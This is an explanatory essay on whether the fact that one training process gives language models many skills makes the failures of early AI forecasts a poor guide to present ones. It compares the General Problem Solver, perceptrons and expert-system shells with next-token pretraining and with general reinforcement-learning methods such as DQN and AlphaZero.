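# Does it matter for AI forecasts that one training recipe yields many skills?

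## What is the argument from a single training recipe?

Researchers have forecast human-level artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and the first forecasts were wrong by decades. Predictions of rapid progress today therefore face the objection that experts were confident before and were wrong. The argument from a single training recipe is one reply. According to this argument, early AI researchers built a separate system for each field, so a good chess program was little evidence that a good translator was near. A modern language model gets its skill at translation, programming, law exams and much else from one general training process. A process that has already produced so many skills will probably produce more, so the old failures are a poor guide to present forecasts.

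A training *recipe* is the general procedure developers use to train a model. For language models, it has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the first and broader stage, a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and other data. Nobody writes instructions for particular tasks at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

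*Post-training* then shapes the pretrained model with examples, human preferences or rewards. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a good score. In mathematics and coding, the score often comes from an automatic check of the answer. An *RL environment* is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring attempts, that developers build to train a model. *Transfer* means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. *Domain-specific work* is human effort, data or design that serves only one field. The recipe includes some of this work. Post-training takes a great deal of human labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and can include further training on a large collection of radiological images.

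### What the early researchers predicted

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made the best-known predictions on 14 November 1957, in a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had worked out the content with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

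Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a book chapter on Simon. In 1968, when the ten years were up, the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI predictions. The chess prediction came true about thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where the prediction had appeared (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon replied that the predictions were a highly successful piece of futurology, and that in the same position he would make them again.

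In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources and found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, wrote in 1967 that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the reach of machines. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

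But Muehlhauser also found that popular retellings exaggerate. In a much-quoted line from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". In context, he meant technical capability, and he still expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some kinds of problem solving and in jobs with rough, changeable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. The most extravagant quotation of the period is disputed. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying so, and the article contains many obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machines within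 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

Muehlhauser doubts that the next boom, in the early 1980s, was a second failed prophecy of human-level AI, as it is often described. Investors and companies were mostly excited about expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists in one field, and about the money these could save. A large collection of published forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Senior researchers were also nervous about the enthusiasm, and in 1984, near the top of the boom, they coined the phrase "AI winter" as a warning.

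The objection from history rests on less evidence than people tend to assume. Only one set of forecasts of human-level AI clearly failed, and it came from a small group of very prominent scientists. The failure is still awkward, because those scientists knew the technology better than almost anyone. Yet Muehlhauser thinks a careful outsider could have predicted it, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser judges that critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. If the failure was predictable from the methods, it makes sense to judge present forecasts by present methods, as proponents of the recipe argument propose.

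### The argument in steps

Sceptics who reason from the record see a field of booms and busts. Denning and Lewis, in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable*, date the third boom to the early 1990s and the arrival of machine learning, and warn of another bust if general intelligence turns out to be beyond machines. Against this, the argument runs:

1. Engineers produced each early success separately. They put knowledge of the task into the program by hand, and the next task needed a new program.
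2. A language model's skills come from one process. Developers pretrain and post-train a single model, which ends up able to do many different things.
3. Success from one process is better evidence about the next skill than an equal number of successes from separate projects.
4. So the failure of the early forecasts should count for less against present ones.

Engineers kept building separate systems for separate skills well beyond the early decades of AI. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* gives three famous examples: the chess program Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-show winner Watson, and the Go program AlphaGo. Deep Blue and Watson could not play Go, and AlphaGo could not play chess or answer quiz questions even at a basic level. Attempts at something broader included the General Problem Solver of the late 1950s, which *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021)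 describes as a failure. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) makes the bold claim that one recipe now covers software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and the control of a mouse and keyboard.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Without it, the argument would be an example of what a *Fortune* writer in 1982 called the "first-step fallacy", which is treating a simple program that works as proof that the same approach will lead to a truly intelligent one. Even with step 3, the conclusion is modest, because step 4 only weakens one reason for doubt. It gives no date, and someone could accept all four steps and still expect slow progress because they think that data or money will run short, or that the remaining skills are harder than the ones AI already has.

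The argument also uncomfortably resembles the thinking it is meant to replace. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, that chess was as good a place as any to isolate them, and that the principles would then carry over to other work. They too expected success in one area to spread, but they had no system in which it had visibly done so. A proponent of the recipe argument can point to one. How much that difference matters depends on whether a language model's skills really come from something they have in common, or only from the same very large body of data.

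In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about AI hype, grant that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that learn from examples, is unusually general compared with earlier machine learning. But they deny that success with one kind of problem justifies confidence about another. They consider recognising an object in a picture, judging an essay and predicting whether a person will commit a crime to be radically different problems, and in the last of these the best systems barely beat simple statistics. They also cite a team of data scientists in car financing who struggled even to define what their model should predict. Language models have since taken on many broad tasks, which weakens the objection where it concerned language. The objection still applies to social prediction, and new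 skills do not answer it unless they include tasks of that kind.

### Breadth and origin

The argument depends on a difference that ordinary measures of AI leave out, between the breadth of a system's skills and their origin. *Breadth* is how many different kinds of task the system can do now. *Origin* is whether its skills were each engineered separately or all came from one shared process.

Most definitions of general AI concern breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems by the range of task domains they have mastered, up to the full set of human cognitive tasks. An influential earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues also grades breadth, and judges systems by their performance rather than the process behind it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. This approach is sensible for a regulator or a customer, who needs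 to know what a system can do today, but a forecaster wants to know what comes next. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", comes closer to what a forecaster needs in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he describes narrow AI as systems that a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure when the task or its context changes a little.

Suppose one company sells a bundle of twenty hand-built programs, including a chess player, a tax calculator and a French translator, and a rival sells one trained model that does the same twenty tasks equally well. The two products would get the same score on any test of breadth. Now a customer asks for a twenty-first skill, drafting contracts. The first company has to hire people who understand contracts and start a new project. Its twenty earlier successes show mainly that such projects can work when engineers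 choose the task. The second company may find that its model can already draft a passable contract, since its other skills weren't programmed one by one either. If the model drafts a bad one, the company learns something about the limits of its training process.

Real models can fall between these two. If the second company got its twenty skills by building a separate RL environment for each, then a single model holds them all, but the labour behind them resembles the labour behind the bundle. An outsider can't tell this from test scores and has to know how the developer trained the model.

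### Three things "one recipe" can mean

People who talk about a single training recipe may be making any of three claims, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another. The following sections test each claim.

1. One algorithm, trained afresh for each task. Developers use the same sort of neural network and the same learning method for Go and for speech recognition, but they collect separate data and end up with separate models.
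2. One trained model with many skills. The same network translates, writes code and answers questions about chemistry.
3. Training on one skill improves others. Practice at mathematics, say, makes the model better at legal reasoning. This is transfer.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, describes how AI applications came to have more and more in common. With machine learning, many applications could use the same learning algorithm. With deep learning they could also use the same network design, and with large pretrained models such as GPT-3 they could use the same model.

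The idea of a shared algorithm is old. A text on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's website, from the second neural-network boom, which followed expert systems, describes the appeal of letting a network learn a task by trial and error instead of working out the details by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most of the core technical ideas of deep learning were in place by 1986, but the data and computers available then were too small to show what those ideas could do. Someone who believed in the shared algorithm in 1986 would have been largely right about the method but could still have been wrong by decades about when it would work.

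A shared model is newer and more useful than a shared recipe. According to IEEE's *Foundation models*, developers used to train a separate model for each task, but now train one general model and specialise it. But a model can have many skills that don't help one another, if it learned each from a different part of the data. Adding a skill would then require new data, though no new program, and in some fields good data is the main expense.

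Transfer between skills would matter most for forecasts, because progress in fields where training is easy would carry over to fields where it is hard. The recipe already provides some transfer, since developers pretrain a model to predict text and then adapt it to other tasks. To check whether training in one skill also improves another, a developer can train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on law. If only its mathematics improves, one model can still have many skills, but the developer has to train them separately.

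## Were early AI systems built by hand, one domain at a time?

Early AI researchers largely engineered their finished programs one domain at a time, but their goals were often more general. In 1957 Newell and Simon began work on a program meant to solve problems of any kind. Other researchers soon had a learning rule that did not depend on the task, and in the 1980s companies sold expert-system software that contained no knowledge of any field. A fair comparison with language models has to separate the general part of each old system from the part that a person had to add for each new task.

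### What the programmers supplied

Newell, Simon and the RAND programmer Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three had started with geometry and switched to logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic.

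Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program the axioms, the rules of inference and four methods of looking for a proof, which they describe in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958). The substitution method tries to turn a known theorem into the one to be proved by replacing variables and connectives. The detachment method works backwards. To prove B, it finds a known theorem "A implies B" and then tries to prove A. Two chaining methods handle goals of the form "A implies C". Forward chaining starts from a known theorem "A implies B" and then has to prove "B implies C". Backward chaining starts from a known theorem "B implies C" and then has to prove "A implies B".

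The program had to prove "p implies p". It tried substitution first but found no theorem similar enough. It then tried detachment, which produced the hopeless subproblem of proving p by itself. Finally, forward chaining found the known theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left only "(p or p) implies p" to prove, and that is an axiom.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, about half of them in under a minute each. Newell and colleagues estimated that exhaustive search, without the program's heuristics, would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes. But the program's success also depended on the order in which people gave it problems. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory, took fifteen minutes when it had the axioms and one well-chosen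 earlier theorem, and failed when it had only the axioms.

All of this work was about logic. When Newell and his two colleagues turned to chess in 1957, they wrote another program. They acknowledged that a program describes one organism in one class of situations and needs modifying when either changes.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, written at IBM in the 1950s, was only partly built by hand. It scored a board position by adding up features, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It learned by adjusting the weights through play. Samuel chose the features, though, and they were specific to checkers, so the weights were of no use in another game.

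SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, looked far more general than it was. A user could type instructions and questions in ordinary English about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and the program would move the blocks and answer. Winograd had written the grammar, the word meanings and the procedures for moving things to fit that one small world. Before SHRDLU could discuss cooking, someone would have had to program a simulated kitchen and the words and procedures to go with it.

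Expert systems were the most openly hand-built of the early AI systems. In a medical system, one rule might be that a white blood cell count under 2,500 is low (Shadbolt, 2022, *From So Simple a Beginning*). The program chains many such rules to reach a diagnosis. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, worked this way on infections. R1, later called XCON, used rules to configure minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it after a former colleague at Digital suggested the problem. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, he was also motivated by friendly taunting from Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, who liked to point out that Carnegie Mellon's work on rule-based programs had never been applied to a real task.

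These systems were useful inside their fields, but Brooks complained in 1988 that they were extremely brittle in situations outside the narrow range their rules covered, and that broadening them had been frustratingly difficult. They also could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever the field changed. Even a good system covered only a small part of a professional's work. Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* (2026) that automating diagnosis did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of what they do.

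So far the history fits the argument well. If these had been the only early AI programs, the early forecasters would simply have mistaken separate successes for a trend.

### The General Problem Solver

Some early AI systems were built by hand for a single domain, and several of Newell and Simon's students did excellent work that way. Newell and Simon themselves did not want to spend their careers writing one program per task. They believed that problem solving had a common structure. As early as 1958, Newell and colleagues predicted that the program a person uses for mathematics would resemble the one the same person uses for chess. The same belief lay behind the hopes for chess, which Newell had picked for his first AI project in the mid-1950s because people saw it as a difficult form of thought. The boldest version of this belief was the "physical symbol system hypothesis", which held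 that a machine that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence. Shadbolt cites it as typical of the period's confidence.

The General Problem Solver (GPS), begun in 1957, was an attempt to put the common structure into one program. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a chapter from a programming textbook, describes the goal as a single program that could solve any problem, "given a suitable description of the problem". Most of the difficulty came from the need for a suitable description.

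GPS represents a problem with four ingredients. *Objects* are the situations that can arise, including the starting point and the goal. *Operators* are actions that turn one object into another. *Differences* are the ways in which two objects can fail to match. A *table of connections* lists, for each difference, the operators that might reduce it. The program then runs a method called means-ends analysis:

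1. Compare the current object with the goal and find the differences.
2. Take the most important difference, according to a ranking.
3. Look up an operator that tends to reduce that difference.
4. Apply the operator if possible. If something prevents this, treat the obstacle as a new, smaller problem and start again at step 1.
5. Compare the result with the goal, and repeat until nothing differs.

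Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate the method with a trip. Someone in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The biggest difference between where the traveller is and the goal is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. The traveller can't board a plane yet because they have no ticket and aren't at an airport. Getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subproblems, which the same method handles.

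In principle, this procedure applies to almost any problem. In logic, GPS might have to transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". One difference is the position of R, which GPS corrects with an operator that swaps the two halves of an "and". It then has to turn "not-P implies Q" into "Q or P". The definition of "implies" gives "not-not-P or Q", cancelling the two negations gives "P or Q", and a swap gives "Q or P". The five steps are not specific to logic, but the operators, the differences and the rule for cancelling negations are, and a programmer had to write them.

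The missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle shows how widely the same method could be applied. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and anyone can row. If the missionaries on either bank are outnumbered, the cannibals eat them.

At the start, the difference between the situation and the goal is that six people are on the wrong bank. The relevant operator is a boatload. Suppose one missionary and one cannibal cross. Four people remain, but the boat is now on the far side, so no further boatload can leave. The obstacle becomes a subproblem: bring the boat back. If the cannibal rows it back, three cannibals will face two missionaries, so the missionary must do it. The rest of a shortest solution, which takes eleven crossings in all, goes like this:

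- Two cannibals cross and one returns.
- Two missionaries cross, and one missionary and one cannibal return.
- Two missionaries cross and one cannibal returns.
- Two cannibals cross and one returns.
- Two cannibals cross.

The sixth crossing is the difficult one, because two people have to go back, which reduces the number on the far bank from four to two. Sending back one person, of either kind, would break the rule about numbers, and sending back the two who just arrived would undo the last move. But a program that had to reduce the visible difference at every move would reject this crossing, because it looks like a step in the wrong direction.

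A human had to do a good deal of thinking before GPS could start on any of this. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents one version in enough detail to measure that contribution. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. For each kind of task, a programmer added what Newell calls a task environment, and GPS-2-2 had two complete ones.

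| What a person supplied | Symbolic logic | Missionaries and cannibals |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Logical expressions | Who is on each bank, and where the boat is |
| Operators | Rewriting rules, such as "A or B" into "B or A" | Boatloads, with a special routine to carry them out |
| Differences, their ranking and the table of connections | Written for logic | Written for the puzzle |
| Extra routines | Handling of double negation; tests of which operators are worth trying | A test that pairs off missionaries and cannibals on a bank |
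| Approximate size | 2,100 words | 900 words |

By this measure GPS was more general than its reputation suggests. The puzzle needed about a fifth as much code as the core, and logic needed a little under half as much. But the amount of code doesn't reflect the harder part of the work, which was deciding how to represent the problem. Somebody had to notice that the names of the six people don't matter, only how many of each kind are on each bank. The puzzle has 128 possible situations if you track names but 32 if you track only counts, including the ones that break the rule. GPS was given the simpler version. The computer scientist Saul Amarel studied how the way people formulate a problem affects how efficiently a machine can solve it. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* treats this link as something researchers must understand before a machine can choose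 good formulations by itself.

Newell also describes what it would take to add a third subject, trigonometric identities, which researchers had simulated by hand but not yet run on GPS. The programmer would need new routines to read and print formulas, a list of operators, a ranking of differences and a new table of connections. One operator, which simplifies expressions by rules such as x + x = 2x, had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version of the program. Nobody had settled how GPS should represent numbers. GPS's operators also assumed a fixed structure, so sums with an indefinite number of terms would have taken extra ingenuity, and Newell left them out. Trigonometry was meant to be the easy case because it resembles logic, while chess would have been much harder to fit into GPS. Even for trigonometry, Newell warned that the work "requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS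 works".

So in 1963 the general program had two subjects, and its own inventor expected a third to take a specialist some time.

George Ernst made generality the subject of his 1966 thesis at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which led to Ernst and Newell's book *GPS* (1969). By then the General Problem Solver (GPS) had tackled eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration and the completion of letter series. That was broad for a 1960s program, and it shows that early AI had at least one system with more than one skill. But the tasks were small and formal, and success at one did not make the next any easier to set up. Much of the difficulty lay in representation, the subject of Ernst and Newell's earlier paper, *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967). A format had to be general enough to represent many kinds of problem, yet specific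 enough for GPS's methods to work on them.

Newell and Simon found other faults by comparing GPS with recordings of people thinking aloud. People would sketch a rough plan and fill in the details afterwards, which the original GPS could not do. An extended version could, but it never moved back and forth between plan and detail as easily as people did. GPS also tended to pursue ever deeper subproblems without keeping track of the whole problem. In some puzzles, people seemed to rely on separate pieces of knowledge about the situation rather than on a single overall method.

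Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, concludes that the search for general problem-solving strategies failed. In Ohlsson's view, the theory that people solve unfamiliar problems by searching selectively through possible steps survives. It is still central to the psychology of problem solving, but it is seriously incomplete because it doesn't explain where the possible steps and the search strategies come from. In GPS, the programmer supplied them.

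### A learning rule for any task

The perceptron was general in a different way. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1958 as a simple model of a nerve cell. It takes several input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, it fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and θ the threshold. Training consists of showing it examples with known answers. In the usual form of the rule, each weight changes after each example by

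η(t − y)x,

where t is the correct answer (1 for "fire", 0 for "don't"), y is the perceptron's answer, x is the input that the weight belongs to, and η is a small step size. If the perceptron stays silent when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs go up. If it fires wrongly, they go down. If it is right, nothing changes.

This rule isn't specific to any subject, so the same few lines can sort letters or medical readings. For each new task, a person still had to decide what the inputs would measure and then collect and label new examples, and the algorithm had to learn a new set of weights. In the previous section's terms, this is one algorithm trained afresh for each task. Researchers had it within two years of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI.

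Some of them also reached the modern conclusion that computers should be taught instead of programmed. In a 1962 paper that Brooks revisited in 2025, Bernard Widrow of Stanford proposed an "adaptive computer" whose programmers would find suitable training examples. Widrow had a working machine with 102 adjustable weights and six artificial neurons, which were close relatives of the perceptron. After eight months, the team discovered that about a quarter of the weights were not adjusting because of bad soldering and sloppy manufacturing, and that the machine had learned to work around the faults. The next version was to have about 1,500 weights. Brooks thinks Widrow had the right idea, but that it needed decades of work by thousands of people and more than a billion times as many weights.

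The perceptron also had a mathematical limit. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of such units cannot compute certain simple functions. The standard example is "exclusive or", which requires the unit to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ is at least 0. With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ > θ. With only the second on, it must also fire, so w₂ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. So the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is the wrong answer. Training can't fix this because no correct set of weights exists.

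Networks with several layers escape this limit, and by the mid-1980s researchers had a practical way to train them. But the field had achieved little with the perceptron's very general learning rule, and Senator notes that most researchers had given up on perceptrons in the meantime.

Widrow's description of teaching by example could also apply to machine learning today, but in 1962 it would have been a poor reason to expect rapid progress.

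### Rules without a subject

In 1970, AI researchers still respected general methods. Nilsson's *A Survey of the Literature on Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1970) cited more than 150 references and grouped research on problem solving, game playing and theorem proving under three broad approaches. Over the next decade, researchers turned their attention to programs that contained a great deal of knowledge about one subject. Supporters of these programs used the slogan "in the knowledge lies the power".

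The new programs used an idea that came out of work on the old general one, GPS. Frustrated with GPS, Newell and Simon had begun to store knowledge as separate if-then rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. Newell lectured on the idea at Stanford in 1967. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan were in the audience and went on to use such rules in DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures and became the ancestor of all expert systems.

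An expert system keeps its rules apart from its *inference engine*, the part that applies them. Without the rules, what remains is called a *shell*, and in principle it can reason about any subject. The MYCIN researchers removed their program's knowledge of infections, called the remainder EMYCIN, and gave it a new set of rules for interpreting tests of lung function. The engine carried over to the new field, but a person again had to extract the rules from specialists, write them down and check them.

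According to Senator, investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985 alone, and companies such as Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp sold shells as products. The shells turned out not to be a viable business, and none of the four companies exists today. Customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their own field, because acquiring that knowledge and writing it down was the main cost of an expert system, and a customer who bought an empty shell still had to pay for it.

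People in the field called this the knowledge-engineering bottleneck, and many thought it was the main obstacle even to special-purpose AI. Systems were also expensive to keep up to date. Shadbolt lists inflated expectations and the difficulty of maintaining large systems among the causes of the disenchantment that followed the boom.

Researchers tried to get around the bottleneck. At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and several colleagues started a project in 1975 to build very large rule-based systems, with tens of thousands of rules. Within a year they had concluded that nobody could write so many rules by hand and that they would have to teach the program by instruction. They built several systems, but none could take general instructions or grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure", although it produced tools that others used for years, and McDermott went on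 to build R1. The later CYC project instead set out to write down common-sense knowledge once, in a form that programs in many fields could share. Other groups hoped that machine learning would build the rules automatically.

Of the early projects in this history, the one at Carnegie Mellon came closest to attempting what language models now do. Its members understood that a general engine was not enough, and that someone also had to find a general, low-effort way to fill it with knowledge.

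### What is left of the contrast

Early AI researchers had at least three general methods: one for solving problems, one for learning, and one for applying knowledge. They were proud of these methods, and later neural network researchers turned out to be building on the right idea. The first step of the argument, "They built everything separately, and we have a general method", is therefore false and needs rewording. If having a general method were enough to justify a confident forecast, the forecasts of the 1960s would have been justified too.

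One remaining difference is that language models have been shown to handle far more kinds of task than early systems did, so many more that exact counts hardly matter. GPS, the strongest early example, handled eleven kinds, mostly puzzles and exercises that fitted its format of objects and operators. A language model can work with a legal contract or a badly written email, which GPS could not, and with a great many other things its developers never had in mind.

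Newell and Simon drew the first flowchart of GPS in October 1957, and Simon made his famous predictions in November. At that point, the team had a logic program, an unfinished chess program and a good plan for a general program, which had not yet solved a single problem. So Simon made his predictions before anyone could know how widely the method would work. Ernst and Newell published their results more than ten years later, after his deadline for a computer chess champion had passed.

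The other difference is the human work that each new skill required. For GPS, a specialist had to decide which features of the problem mattered and translate them into the program's terms. For a perceptron, someone had to choose the inputs and label the examples. For a shell, someone had to get the rules from an expert, which took more work than everything else. In each case, the general part was finished early, but people always had more work to do on the specific part. Senator describes language models as the newest way of capturing knowledge, after hand-coding and learning from data, with the knowledge now coming from the mass of ordinary writing on the internet. On that view, the important change since the 1980s is that most of the knowledge is now added in bulk, from text that people wrote for other reasons. A user can also describe a new problem in plain English, which removes much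 of the translating that GPS required.

This second difference is more important for forecasting, and it is a matter of degree. IBM's Watson shows how misleading a broad demonstration can be. It won a quiz show that ranged over general knowledge, but nobody could tell from the broadcast how much work the next field would take. According to Shadbolt, turning Watson into a physician, which had seemed plausible after its win, proved very difficult, and IBM's health business ended up with assistants for routine tasks.

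Anyone who wants to set the old failures aside should therefore check whether adding a skill takes less work as the skills accumulate. For GPS it didn't. The eleventh task needed its own objects, operators and differences, just as the first had, and the program could reuse nothing from its ten earlier successes.

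## How does one training objective produce many skills?

The General Problem Solver needed new parts for every task. In pretraining, developers train a model to reduce a single measure, the *next-token loss*, whether the text is a recipe, a court ruling or a computer program.

### The next-token loss

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a document, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A confident right guess costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The loss is the average penalty. For a text of n tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, it is

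L = −(1/n) [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)],

where p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first.

Suppose a model reads "The dog chased the cat", with each word as one token, and gives the words these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Penalty (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| chased | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
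| cat | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The penalties add up to 11.51, and dividing by five gives a loss of 2.30. A model that gave each of the five words a probability of 0.10 would have the same loss. If training raised the probability of "cat" from 0.20 to 0.40, the loss would fall to 2.16.

To lower the loss, the training procedure slightly changes the model's weights after each batch of text. In the simplest version, each weight in the last layer changes by η(t − p)x, where η is the learning rate, x is the weight's input, p is the probability the model gave a token, and t is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise. This is the perceptron's rule with a probability in place of a yes-or-no answer. The procedure then passes the errors back through the earlier layers and adjusts their weights too.

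### Three fragments of text

The pretraining text contains every sort of writing, so the next token depends on different things in different places. Jason Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models*, a blog post by a researcher then at OpenAI, includes the first two of these examples:

- "3 + 8 + 4 =" continues with "15".
- "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" continues with "bonita".
- "def area(width, height): return width *", a line in the programming language Python, continues with "height".

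A model that has learned only which words are common will do badly on all three fragments. Suppose it gives the right token a probability of 0.1 each time, for a penalty of 2.30. If it raised that probability to 0.9, the penalty would drop to 0.11. The reduction is the same for each fragment, but the model needs to learn something different to achieve it. For the first, it needs a way of adding or a memory of this particular sum. For the second, it needs some Spanish. For the third, it needs to keep track of the names the programmer has just defined, and it helps to have learned how people calculate areas. Nobody labels the fragments as arithmetic, translation and programming. The training procedure adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty.

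Wei therefore describes next-word prediction as learning a huge number of tasks at once. Many are odd tasks that no researcher would have set, such as predicting where a comma goes. Some are impossible, like predicting the word that follows "Jason Wei's favorite color is".

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) makes the point more formally. Learning a single task means estimating p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input. A system that performs many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), since it may need to translate or summarise the same sentence. Ordinary language can express the task, input and output as a single string, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French version. Training on translation alone would score the model only on the French words, while pretraining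 scores it on every word in the string, including the French ones. So a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.

This argument applies to a perfect predictor, and real training stops well short of producing one. In small preliminary tests, Radford and colleagues found that models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit teaching. The training text must also contain examples of the task. They found that people often translate in passing on the web, as in an article where someone hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

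The same reasoning helps explain language models' weaknesses. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers can predict where a model will succeed or fail by considering what next-word prediction on internet text requires. If a kind of problem rarely appears in text, getting better at it barely lowers the loss.

### One algorithm, many networks

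Before researchers had one model with many skills, they had one algorithm that could learn many skills separately. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a neural network built at the AI company DeepMind to play Atari video games. The network receives the last four screen images and estimates, for each possible action, how many points will eventually follow. Training moves the estimate for an action towards

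r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the number of points just won, Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate for taking action a′ after the next screen s′, and "max" selects the best such action. The number γ, which is less than 1, makes later points count for less.

Mnih and colleagues gave the network no information about any particular game and used the same design and settings for all seven games they tried. Their one adjustment was to count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1, because scores vary widely between games. The method beat all earlier learning methods on six games and a human expert on three. By 2015 the team had extended it to 49 games and exceeded human-level performance on 29, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained difficult.

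Each game still needed its own training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which improved on the method, describes the goal as a single algorithm that learns each game separately, and reports that training took about a week per game on one graphics processor. Training on 49 games therefore took about 49 weeks of processor time and produced 49 sets of weights.

Early failures led researchers to underestimate how widely an older version of this idea could apply. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Mnih and colleagues recount that attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice helped the program explore. Twenty years later, with far better hardware and some changes to the algorithm,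 a close relative of the method worked on video games.

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, took the shared algorithm further. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a network that looks at a board position and gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the final result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations and returns better move probabilities, π. The program plays itself to the end of the game, which gives a result z of +1, 0 or −1. Training then reduces

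(z − v)² − π · ln p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part improves the prediction of who will win. The second has the same form as the next-token loss, with moves in place of tokens.

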